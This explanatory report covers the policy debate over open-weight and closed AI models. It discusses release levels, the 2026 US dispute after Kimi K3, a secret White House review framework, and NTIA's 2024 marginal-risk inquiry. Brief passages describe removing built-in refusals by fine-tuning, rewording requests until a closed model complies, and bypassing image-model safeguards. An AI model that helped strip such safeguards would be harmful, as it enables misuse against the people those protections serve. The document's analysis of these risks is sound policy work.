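# Open and Closed AI Models: Whether Both Are Needed, and How the Choice Is Framed in Safety Policy

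## What open and closed mean for an AI model

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, in the form of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The weights of a closed model stay with the developer or with hosts it chooses, and everyone else uses the model through an app or a programming interface. Both kinds are common. The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi K3 model, while the American company Anthropic sells access to its Claude models without releasing their weights. Openness is more a matter of degree than a choice between two categories, although people who argue about safety policy often treat it as the latter. How open a model is depends on which parts the developer releases, to whom, and on what terms.

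### The parts of a model

A language model is a long calculation that turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and predicts the next piece of text. The *architecture* is the layout of that calculation. The *weights* are the numbers it multiplies by, and they start out more or less random. During training, a program runs the model on examples, measures how wrong each prediction was, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the weights contain what the model has learned. A model the size of Meta's Llama 4 has hundreds of billions of weights, according to *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* in the newsletter aicentral, and the file that holds them can take up several hundred gigabytes.

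Weights, architecture and inference code (the software that runs a finished model) are enough to run a model on one's own machines and to change it. *Fine-tuning* means training a finished model a little further on a smaller set of examples, such as legal contracts, medical notes or text in a minority language. Some methods train a small add-on instead of every weight, which cuts the work to hours on a single high-end chip, according to aicentral. By contrast, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

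An outsider needs the training data, or at least a good description of it, to learn which texts a model was trained on and which the developer filtered out beforehand, because nobody can work this out from the weights. With the training code, others can see how the developer processed the data and can try to repeat the training. With checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training, researchers can watch an ability appear. Documentation is the easiest part to publish. A *model card* describes a model's purpose, training data, test results and safety features, but readers mostly have to take it on trust unless the developer also releases some of the other parts.

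Ai2, an American non-profit institute, publishes the data, code and checkpoints for its Olmo models along with the weights. Its *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) lists research that used these additional materials. Arb Research and several universities examined Olmo 3's training data and checkpoints and found that paraphrased copies of benchmark questions can inflate a model's apparent progress. Researchers at Northeastern and Johns Hopkins checked whether a model's stated knowledge cutoff matches the information it actually relies on. Ai2 has an obvious interest in calling full openness essential to such work, but the claim is hard to dispute for the benchmark study, which required searching the training data for paraphrased questions. In November 2026 Ai2 added Olmicro, a set of five small models (275 million to 2.7 billion parameters) with checkpoints from throughout training, so researchers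 can return to a halfway point, change the training recipe and compare the results.

### From internal use to full release

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, looked at how developers had released generative systems between 2018 and 2022 and arranged their methods on a scale of six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through a programming interface (an API), downloadable, and fully open. Bengio and colleagues use seven levels. They leave out staging, divide API access by whether customers can fine-tune, and divide the open end by licence. Put together, with a row for models that only chosen partners may use, the range runs like this:

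| Release mode | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal only | Read what the developer announces, if anything | Flamingo (Google) |
| Chosen partners | Use the model if the developer approves them | Mythos (Anthropic) |
| Hosted | Use it through one app or website | Midjourney v7 |
| API | Send requests from their own software | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) |
| API with fine-tuning | Also adapt it, on the developer's servers | GPT-5 (OpenAI), as of February 2026 |
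| Open-weight | Download it, run it, change it | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) |
| Weights, data and code, with limits on use | Also study and repeat the training, within the licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Weights, data and code, without limits on use | All of this for any purpose | Olmo 3 (Ai2) |

The example in the top row is old because outsiders can only name an internal model if its developer has talked about it. Solaiman points out that at the far end of the scale, even the model's existence is secret.

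The eight rows combine separate choices about when a model is released, who can use it and for what purposes. Developers can stage a release over time, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months and studied the possible harms in between. Anyone can now download GPT-2, so the same model has held two positions on the scale. Developers can also restrict an app, an API or even a download to approved users, although Solaiman considers gated downloads unreliable because an approved user can pass the file on. Licences can limit the purposes a model is used for, even when anyone can download it. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) reports that the French company Mistral lets people download Medium 3.5 under a modified licence with an exception based on revenue, so the model is not free for every business to use.

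The word "closed" is no more precise than "open". It covers both a chatbot that anyone can use and a model that only a few people in one laboratory can access, and these raise rather different questions. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) concedes that the two-way split is reductive but keeps it because publishing the weights differs in kind from the other steps along the scale. This seems right, because publishing the weights changes what a developer can do afterwards.

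### What a developer gives up with the weights

Every request to a closed model passes through computers that the developer or its chosen host controls. The developer can therefore log requests and look for signs of abuse, refuse or suspend accounts, patch the model for all users at once, or withdraw it altogether. It has none of these powers over copies that people download and run on their own machines.

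This greatly affects *safeguards*, the measures meant to stop people from using a model for harm. Some safeguards are built into the model. The developer fine-tunes it on examples of dangerous requests and refusals until it declines such requests. Other safeguards surround the model, such as filters that check questions and answers, caps on the number of requests, identity checks, and staff who investigate suspicious accounts. Someone who downloads the weights gets none of these surrounding safeguards unless they install their own. The refusals do come with the download, but because they are stored in the weights, further fine-tuning can remove them. Researchers use the term *tamper resistance* for the amount of further training a safeguard can survive, which varies with the method. OpenAI fine-tuned its own gpt-oss models for harmful tasks before publishing them, partly to learn how far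 an attacker might get.

A developer cannot undo the publication of a model's weights. Hugging Face and GitHub, where most people find such files, can delete a model, and Bengio and colleagues think this is a real obstacle to casual misuse. It does not stop a determined person who has saved a copy or found one elsewhere. The developer can also release a corrected version of a faulty model, but nobody has to install it, and a product built on the faulty version keeps the fault until the company updates it.

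A release can be irreversible even if the developer didn't intend it. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image model Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but according to Solaiman, they leaked 12 days after the service opened. Theft would be just as irreversible. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, though they doubt that AI data centres could stop the most capable attackers.

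The distinction is also less clear in practice because many users of open-weight models never download them. They send their requests to a company that runs the model, often through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. Eight of the ten models that handled the most text on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). A company that hosts an open-weight model can monitor use, refuse requests and patch the model on its own servers, much as Anthropic can with Claude. But the original developer cannot make the host do so, and a customer whom one host turns away can try another or run the model on their own hardware.

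### What a downloader gains

The most immediate gain from an open model is privacy. A hospital or law firm that runs one on its own computers does not have to send patient records or case files to anyone else. It can also modify the model as it likes, whereas customers of a closed model can fine-tune it only in the ways the developer offers, if any.

People who download a model can also inspect it more closely than API customers, who see only its outputs and have to infer the rest. Such inference sometimes works. EleutherAI, an open research collective, used its testing software to determine the sizes of the GPT-3 models that OpenAI was offering through its API. Researchers who have the weights can look directly at the intermediate numbers that lead to an answer, but they cannot trace the answer back to the training data if the developer published only the weights.

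A downloaded file also stays the same until its owner changes it, whereas the developer decides when to release and retire a closed model. In June 2026 Anthropic retired two Claude models from its API, and every application built on them had to switch to another model or stop working, as aicentral noted. Applications built on downloaded weights would have faced no such deadline.

All of this requires suitable hardware, and the largest models will not run on an ordinary computer. According to Mozilla, the best model that fits on one server scores ten points below the top on a general index of ability, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scores 23 points below. The right to download a leading model is therefore much more useful to a company with a data centre than to a student with a laptop.

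Developers can also transfer abilities from a closed model to an open one without access to the closed model's weights. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model (the "student") to imitate the outputs of a stronger one (the "teacher"). This requires only the teacher's answers, which a closed model provides to paying customers. Keeping the weights secret therefore only partly prevents others from copying the model's abilities.

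### Why most open models are not open source

People in the industry often say "open source" when they mean open weights. Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China* quotes the co-chief executive of Poolside, an American startup, on the demand for "open-source" AI from an American company, but describes Poolside's own models as open-weight. "Open source" has a settled meaning in ordinary software, and the Open Source Initiative, which maintains that definition, has also written one for AI.

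Under version 1.0 of that definition, an AI system is open source if its terms let anyone use it for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. Freedom to modify is worth little without the right materials, so the developer must supply three:

- the parameters, which include the weights;
- the complete code for processing the data, training the system and running it;
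- enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The data requirement in the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* is a compromise. Programmers change software by editing its source code. The nearest equivalent for a model would be the data and code that produced it, but developers often have no right to share all of the data. The definition therefore requires a complete description of everything used in training, including what the developer cannot share. It also requires all the training data that the developer can legally share, a list of the public data and where to find it, and a list of the data that others can obtain from third parties, even if for a fee. Mozilla observed that by not insisting on full datasets, the initiative avoided disqualifying much AI development that is otherwise open.

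The same conditions apply to weights on their own. Even under a generous licence, weights are "open-source weights" in the initiative's sense only if the developer also publishes the code and data information behind them.

Most well-known releases do not meet this definition, usually because of its data requirement. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the data recipe the definition calls for. Others do not meet it because of their licence. Meta attached restrictive conditions to its Llama models and published the code for running them but not for training them, so Bengio and colleagues do not count them as open source.

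Half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report have a licence that the Open Source Initiative has approved for software, but this does not mean they meet its definition of open source AI, according to the initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. A software licence covers whatever the developer releases, which may be very little. In November 2026 the French cloud company OVHcloud launched a small model, Olala mini, as open source under Apache 2.0, one of the approved licences. ITPro's *OVHcloud launches European-trained open source AI model* lists the release's contents as the weights, technical specifications and documents on compliance with the EU's AI Act, but does not list training code or training data.

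Some releases include more than the weights. A public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and published the weights, the data and the training code. Tech.eu describes this release as unusual. Ai2 released *Olmo 3* with what it calls the entire "model flow", traceable back to the training data. Most models that their makers and the press call open source are more accurately called "open-weight".

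## The dispute over open weights in Washington, July to September 2026

Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and within days officials and companies in Washington were arguing about whether Americans should be free to use models like it. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) that the model came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling it from an American model. On 17 July the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, gave a speech in Shanghai that presented openness as China's approach to AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post to warn the AI industry*, observed that this was awkward for American companies that were about to present openness as America's approach.

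### Reports of a ban and the industry's letter

Reports soon spread that some officials wanted to stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. In 2025 the Trump administration had already considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The Commerce Department also considered using its Entity List to block American access to the models without a licence. All of these measures depended on where a model came from, so none would have affected open-weight models made in America.

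It is hard to tell how close the administration came to acting in July. Axios reported that it had weighed sanctions against Chinese labs, but officials told CNN in early August that no ban on Chinese models was being prepared (*Open vs. closed*, 2026).

On Friday 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter against restrictions on open weights. Microsoft led the effort, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), and the first signatories included Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and the French developer Mistral. The text, which Nvidia posted as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), doesn't mention China or Kimi K3. Its signatories defended open weights in general, though the reported threats were much narrower.

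Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared the letter in his first post on X and added, "The world needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models." In the industry, "frontier" means the most capable models of the day, so Huang was asking for open models that rival the best closed ones, not just small, cheap models that a hospital could run on its own computers.

OpenAI and Google did not sign the letter at first. Both joined over the weekend, although they sell mostly closed models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted. More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August, according to Microsoft's page for the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Anthropic was not among them. Several people, including David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business.

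On Monday 27 July Anthropic published *Our position on open-weights models*, a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The same day, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, with more than 25 founding members, to promote open models for defence against cyberattacks. OpenAI and Google stayed out of the alliance, according to CNN, so their signatures on the letter are probably weak evidence of how far they would go to support open models.

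### Where the letter and Amodei agree

The two sides opposed a ban for different reasons. The letter's signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and altered copies are hard to trace. They oppose prohibition because defenders need models as capable as those the attackers use. Amodei argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not reach the people who plan cyberattacks or biological attacks, since they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He grants that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but says this has never been his goal.

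Amodei also accepts most of the signatories' case for access. They argue that start-ups and universities can build on an advanced model without paying to train one, and that customers can keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. They also expect more competition among model developers and among sellers of chips and cloud services. Amodei agrees, although he thinks open weights strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". He calls open-weight models a public good, provided they have no dangerous capabilities. Frontier models are the most likely to have such capabilities, so his agreement with Huang is firm for weaker models but much less certain for the frontier models Huang was asking for.

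The signatories want lawmakers to leave ordinary distillation alone and to deal with unlawful copying through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks". Amodei says he wants the same. But the signatories mainly worry about overly broad rules, while he mainly worries about large distillation operations that, in his view, let Chinese labs stay within months of American ones with far fewer chips. They could easily disagree again once someone had to set a limit on copying.

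### Where they differ

The signatories believe that openness makes safeguards easier to develop, because many researchers can examine an open-weight model, find its weaknesses and work on remedies, just as many programmers can inspect open-source software. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, because it is very difficult to apply guardrails to an open-weight model or monitor its use, and nobody can withdraw it.

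These arguments are partly about different problems. When someone finds a flaw in open-source software, users install the correction because the flaw puts them at risk. The comparison works well for a model that gives unreliable answers or contains a hidden backdoor, since the people who run it want it fixed, but badly for a safeguard against misuse, because a user who wants to do harm has reason to keep the old version or remove the safeguard. Openness can therefore help researchers invent better safeguards without helping anyone keep them in place. Amodei doesn't treat this as settled either. He mentions recent research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in separable parts, which may make open-weight models safer.

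The signatories and Amodei also disagree about whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories argue from cybersecurity, where a defender can use a capable model to find and fix weaknesses before an attack. Amodei, arguing from biology, fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid vaccine development, as an example of how long such work takes.

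Both could be right about their own field. But a developer releases one set of weights, with whatever abilities the model has in either field, so a benefit in cybersecurity would have to be weighed against a possible disaster in biology. The signatories never mention biological weapons. This is the most serious gap in their argument, because their strongest point, that defenders can act as fast as attackers if they have the same tools, doesn't obviously apply to biological weapons.

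The clearest policy difference is over testing. Amodei wants mandatory tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. They would cover cyber risks, biological risks and alignment risks (that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend). Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He thinks the testing would have to be global to work, and that China might agree to some of it because biological weapons threaten China too.

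The signatories also favour rigorous evaluation and ask the government to invest in shared tools for it. But they don't ask for a legal duty to test, and they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Waiting for harm can work with a closed model, because the developer can still patch it, but not with weights that are already public. Amodei's approach of testing before release seems better suited to open-weight models, provided that the tests can detect the danger in advance. If they can't, mandatory testing would delay releases and reassure people without much reason.

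Amodei is most afraid that an authoritarian government will build a more powerful model than any American one and use it for military superiority or repression, a worry that has little to do with open weights. He suggests that the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services, which would be a closed model. He proposes keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China. The signatories, who include the leading seller of such chips, do not discuss this.

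### Three claims within "both"

The people who say that AI needs both open and closed models may have any of three claims in mind:

- both kinds will exist, whatever governments do;
- governments should allow both kinds;
- neither kind would be safe on its own.

The claims are a forecast, a view about law and a view about safety, and a person can accept one without accepting the others. Someone might expect open-weight models to survive any ban and still wish they didn't exist. Someone else might want the law to allow them for the sake of competition but believe that a world with only closed models would be safer.

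| Party | Both will exist | Both should be allowed | Neither alone is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letter's signatories | Not guaranteed; a strong open ecosystem needs political support | Yes | Argued only against relying on closed models |
| Huang | Not argued | Yes, including at the frontier | Implied by "needs both", though he explains only what open models add |
| Amodei | Not argued, but he plans tests for both | Yes, with mandatory tests for capable models | Not claimed; he thinks open weights may carry the higher risk |
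| White House officials, as CNN reported | Not argued | Yes; they want both to succeed | Not argued |

The forecast has the best evidence behind it, at least for the near future. Global Times' *GT Voice* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, cites figures from Vercel's AI Gateway, a service much like OpenRouter. On 25 August open-weight models handled 54 per cent of the text on it and closed models 46 per cent. One service's customers are not the whole market, but both kinds of model clearly had many users. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, relies on much the same expectation when he warns that the United States will leave the global ecosystem to China unless it develops safer open-weight models itself. On this view, American policy can do little to stop people using open models, but it can affect whose models they use.

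All four parties agree on one claim, that governments should allow both open and closed models. This agreement makes the dispute look smaller than it is. Amodei would allow an open-weight frontier model once it had been tested. The signatories want lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions", and some of them would presumably count a mandatory test as one.

Nobody in the dispute fully argues that neither open nor closed models are safe alone. The signatories make half the case when they point out that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that a few closed providers would be a few single points of failure. Amodei's remarks about guardrails and withdrawal could supply the other half, although he does not use them that way. Even if both halves are correct, a mixture isn't necessarily safe. A world with both kinds contains the same downloadable models as a world with only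 open ones, and anyone who wants to misuse them still can. The mixture is safer only if the closed models help counter that misuse, for example by giving defenders stronger tools before attackers can download anything comparable. Huang's "needs both" claim depends on such an argument, which neither he nor the letter provides.

Nvidia, too, was inconsistent in arguing for both kinds of model. When it announced its alliance, it repeated that the world needs closed and open models, but it also told governments that they faced a choice over whether their defences "will sit inside a few opaque systems or be built on open models".

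### The August framework leaves open models out

The White House began working on rules for testing models before Kimi K3 appeared. On 2 June, President Trump signed the order behind them, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). According to a summary by the law firm McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The agencies would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", and would design a voluntary framework for reviewing them. The order rules out treating the framework as a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t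 publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

Officials showed the framework to Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic at the White House on 4 August. The White House did not publish the text, so everything known about it comes from people who attended or heard about the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing these people, reports that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not make clear which capabilities or risks qualify. It excludes open models and specifies that nothing in it restricts them after their release.

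A company that takes part gives the government access to its model for up to 30 days before release. During this time, the company keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits its own employees' access and logs everyone who uses it. Officials from several agencies review the model, and they reportedly asked companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release.

The White House gave no public reason for leaving open models out, and it declined to comment to Axios. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reports that the meetings covered open-source models but gives no details of what was said about them. Others offered explanations. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a public affairs firm, told Axios that the framework was a means of cooperation before release and "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen" (Qwen is a family of models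 from the Chinese company Alibaba). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thought the administration seemed more afraid of an oligopoly of closed AI companies than of Chinese competition.

Hoefer's explanation makes sense for Chinese labs, which have little reason to hand their models to the American government. It doesn't explain the exclusion of American developers of open-weight models such as Nvidia, which could have cooperated as easily as OpenAI and whose staff took part in the meetings. Chan's reading fits better there, but he was guessing at motives.

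Chan also objected that many of the best open models are Chinese, so leaving open models out of the review largely means leaving out China's. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said this could give Chinese companies a boost the administration probably didn't want. The boost may be small, because closed developers can decline the review if they find it burdensome.

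A stronger objection is that releasing weights is irreversible. The Russian technology site iXBT made this point in *Белый дом готовит проверки открытых ИИ-моделей до релиза* (2026), a report on the White House's plans to test open models before release. The framework provides early review for closed models, which can still be corrected later, but not for open models, which can't. Amodei had asked for mandatory tests of both open and closed models eight days earlier, but the administration had chosen voluntary tests of closed ones.

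The exclusion may be temporary. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies at the August meetings that they were considering adding open-weight models. According to iXBT, Wired reported on 12 August that the White House planned to include open models once they reached the level of Anthropic's Mythos class and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Wired expected the change within months, but the White House had published no threshold, list of models or revised text. Participation would presumably remain voluntary, in which case the extension would bring in willing American developers but would not change Moonshot's position.

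The secrecy drew criticism from left and right. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group that favours light regulation, accepted that the government might need to classify the test but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, called the decision disappointing, and Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a freedom of information request for the text. The secrecy is a particular problem for open developers. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House had largely left them out of the preview. If it does extend the framework, many of them will come under rules that their larger closed competitors saw first.

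The framework's text was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that his company submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or say that one took place, so outsiders can't judge whether the reviews of closed models work well enough to be worth extending to open ones.

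### The Open-Source AI Leadership Act

In Congress, Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, introduced a bill on 27 August "to support the adoption and use of American open artificial intelligence models". The quotation is from the bill's official title, as listed in PolicySoup's online bill tracker entry, *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026).

The bill has two main parts, according to *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026). First, the Commerce Department would identify what stops people from adopting American open models, work with companies and start-ups to remove those barriers, and develop policies to help the models compete at home and abroad. Second, it would assess the risks of models from foreign adversaries, including threats to personal and company data and to supply chains, problems with accuracy, censorship, weak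 safeguards against misuse, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The department would publish its findings and compare the foreign models with "qualified" American ones on adoption, cost, capabilities and performance. To qualify, an open model must come from a US person and cannot come from covered nations or entities they control.

As Evans describes it, the bill would not ban any foreign model or require anyone to test an American one. On the question from July, it therefore takes the same position as the letter, that the government should help American open models compete and warn people about Chinese ones, but leave people free to choose.

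Global Times called this a double standard, because the bill promotes American open models while providing for regular public announcements about the dangers of foreign ones. The newspaper has an obvious interest in the matter, but its complaint is partly fair. The risk assessments that Evans describes cover only foreign adversaries' models, yet weak safeguards and knowledge of biological weapons are equally dangerous in an American model that anyone can download. Amodei had made the same point in July, when he wrote that it does not matter whether such models come from China or anywhere else. Some of the other listed risks do depend on a model's origin. For example, a Chinese developer may have trained its model to avoid subjects that Beijing censors, and Americans have reason to want to know.

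Hedlin's proposal of 24 September would partly fill this gap. He wants the government to make safer open-weight models a national priority, whereas Evans's bill, as his office describes it, would help American open models spread without requiring them to be any safer than the Chinese ones they replace.

On 1 September, five days after the bill's introduction, a subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it and sent it to the full committee. That appears to be the latest action on it. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Evans would then have to reintroduce it in a House that his party no longer controls, since Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

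## The 2024 US inquiry and the test of marginal risk

Two years before the dispute over Kimi K3, the US government examined whether to restrict open weights. In an October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to consult the public about the risks and benefits of models with widely available weights, and then to recommend a policy. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the department, ran the inquiry. It published its request for comment on 26 February 2024, received 332 comments, held two public events and issued its report on 30 July (NTIA, 2024).

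### What NTIA found and recommended

The order concerned "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could seriously help someone do things such as build a biological weapon or carry out cyberattacks. It set a minimum size of tens of billions of parameters, and many open models of the time were smaller. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) acknowledges that people were using open models well below that size to make sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent. Some of the clearest harm from open weights therefore came from models the order did not cover.

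NTIA judged open models by their *marginal risk*, the risk a release adds beyond that already posed by existing models and tools. It counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than with existing technology such as search engines, and greater with future open models than with those already in circulation. NTIA used this test to avoid setting stricter rules for open models than for other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits. It added that releasing an unsafe model was not wise just because equally unsafe ones existed.

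NTIA found that no model of the time, open or closed, helped people make biological or chemical weapons more than the information already on the internet did. Anyone who wanted such a weapon would also need materials, equipment and laboratory skills. The agency thought the marginal risk for cyberattacks was unclear, partly because attackers could already get hacking tools such as Metasploit for free. It suspected that, in the near term, open models would help attackers most with phishing and other ways of tricking people.

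NTIA's finding on biology soon went out of date. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The tests left far more doubt than NTIA had expressed in 2024, though they did not prove that the models do help.

NTIA considered three policies: restricting the release of weights, monitoring the risks while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring. It concluded that the evidence showed neither that restrictions were warranted nor that they never would be, and that a ban would make it harder to gather more evidence. Alan Davidson, who headed the agency, told Axios (2024) that the government could not yet measure marginal risk "very precisely", so NTIA had decided to "monitor, but not mandate". The fact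 sheet that NTIA (2024) issued with the report was more positive, presenting the recommendations as support for making powerful models widely available, although the report had left open whether such models did more good than harm.

NTIA proposed that the government collect evidence of risks, evaluate it, and act on it. For each risk, officials would choose warning signs, set a threshold for each sign, and prepare responses in case it was crossed. They would also audit the leading closed models, because open models would probably reach the same abilities within months or years. NTIA called this capability lag the "policymaking runway." Officials could use it to learn of a danger from a closed model before the same danger appeared in a model anyone could download. This is one of the few concrete ways in which having both kinds of model could be safer than having only open ones, and Huang's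 "needs both" claim lacked such an explanation. It works only if somebody is monitoring the closed models and the lag is long enough for officials to act.

NTIA also recognised that researchers mostly study models that developers have already released, so the evidence that would justify a restriction might arrive only after it was too late to impose it. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in AI policy, in which governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Waiting is riskier with open weights because nobody can recall them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that the spread and use of open models are also hard to track, which makes their risks harder to study.

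NTIA's recommendations were not binding, and President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. This ended the order's reporting requirement for AI developers, which could have supplied data for the monitoring. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) notes that the new administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported open-weight models. The government thus kept the permissive part of NTIA's advice, but it appears never to have built the monitoring system that was supposed to make it safe. The White House's voluntary reviews are a partial substitute at best, because they cover closed models and their results stay secret. NTIA wanted developers to test some models before releasing their weights, and it wanted the results made public as far as possible.

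### Six steps, applied to phishing

The day after NTIA's request for comment, 25 researchers published a more detailed version of the marginal-risk test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). Some of them worked at Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which had released their own open models, but most were at universities and other organisations. The paper sets out six steps for assessing a particular misuse of an open model and checks seven published studies against them.

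One was Julian Hazell's 2023 study of spear phishing, in which a scammer writes an email tailored to a particular victim. The table shows what each step requires for this threat and how much of that Kapoor and colleagues found in the study.

| Step | What an analyst would need to establish | What Hazell's study provided |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Who the attackers are, what resources they have, and how they would use the model | A clear account: low-skilled scammers plan the attack and leave the writing to a model |
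| 2. Existing risk | How often such scams succeed without open models, and how much damage they do | Examples of successful scams, but no broader estimate |
| 3. Existing defences | How many of these emails the filters in email services and operating systems already stop | A brief discussion, with little on how well the defences work |
| 4. Marginal risk | Whether open models get more scams past those defences than existing methods do | Nothing |
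| 5. Ease of new defences | Whether better detection or other measures could offset the increase | Some proposals, but no analysis of how robust defences are |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | What the argument takes for granted, and what would happen if that were wrong | No explicit analysis |

Showing that a model writes convincing phishing emails is only the first step. The emails must still get past filters, many of which work equally well on messages written by machines and by people. Writing may not be what limits scammers, because people can already produce such emails cheaply. And if a scammer could get the same emails from a closed model by rewording the request until it complied, the open release adds less risk than it seems to. Kapoor and colleagues insist on this last comparison so that analysts don't assume a closed model's safeguards work.

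Six of the seven studies were incomplete. Those on phishing, malware, disinformation and biological weapons omitted the fourth step, evidence of marginal risk, altogether. The disinformation study, for instance, showed that models make propaganda cheaper to write but left out the cost of distributing it, which Kapoor and colleagues think is probably larger. The study of biological weapons did not compare the model's help with what people could find on the internet.

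The exception was a 2023 study of child sexual abuse material by David Thiel and colleagues. They found that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than one per cent of the material on the forums they examined, traced most of these images to the open model Stable Diffusion, and explained how a surge of them would burden moderators and the police. This shows that the standard is demanding but can be met, at least for a harm that has already begun. It is much harder to meet for a biological attack, because people want to prevent the attack rather than wait for data from it.

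Kapoor and colleagues also applied the steps to two other threats. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software vulnerabilities automatically. Attackers had long had tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and the researchers knew of no case in which an attacker had succeeded with an open model. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because users could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, bypass its safeguards and run it on a phone or laptop. Since the test can give different results for the same release depending on the threat, it can't settle whether open models are dangerous in general.

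The paper's judgement about software vulnerabilities reflects the AI models of its time. Its example showed ChatGPT and Llama 2 each spotting a flaw in a few lines of code, which is modest by 2026 standards. The paper also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved. Anyone who cites its conclusion now needs to check whether these assumptions still hold.

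They said that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but that it can't demonstrate a marginal risk by itself. It doesn't show that the risk is low either. Whether missing evidence counts for or against a release depends on who has the burden of proof, which the six steps don't settle. They acknowledge that the steps also don't weigh risks against benefits or account for unforeseen dangers, and they set aside scenarios in which an AI system itself takes control.

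### When the baseline moves

The test can also go wrong when developers release one model after another. If regulators compare each new model only with the last one, small increases in risk can add up to a large one that nobody approved.

Suppose that 100 attacks of some kind succeed each year before anyone has published a capable open-weight model. A regulator allows any release that would add fewer than five attacks to the current yearly total. Ten developers publish one model each, one after another, and each model adds four attacks a year. All ten models pass, and the yearly total rises to 140. If one developer had proposed a single model that added 40, the regulator would have refused it.

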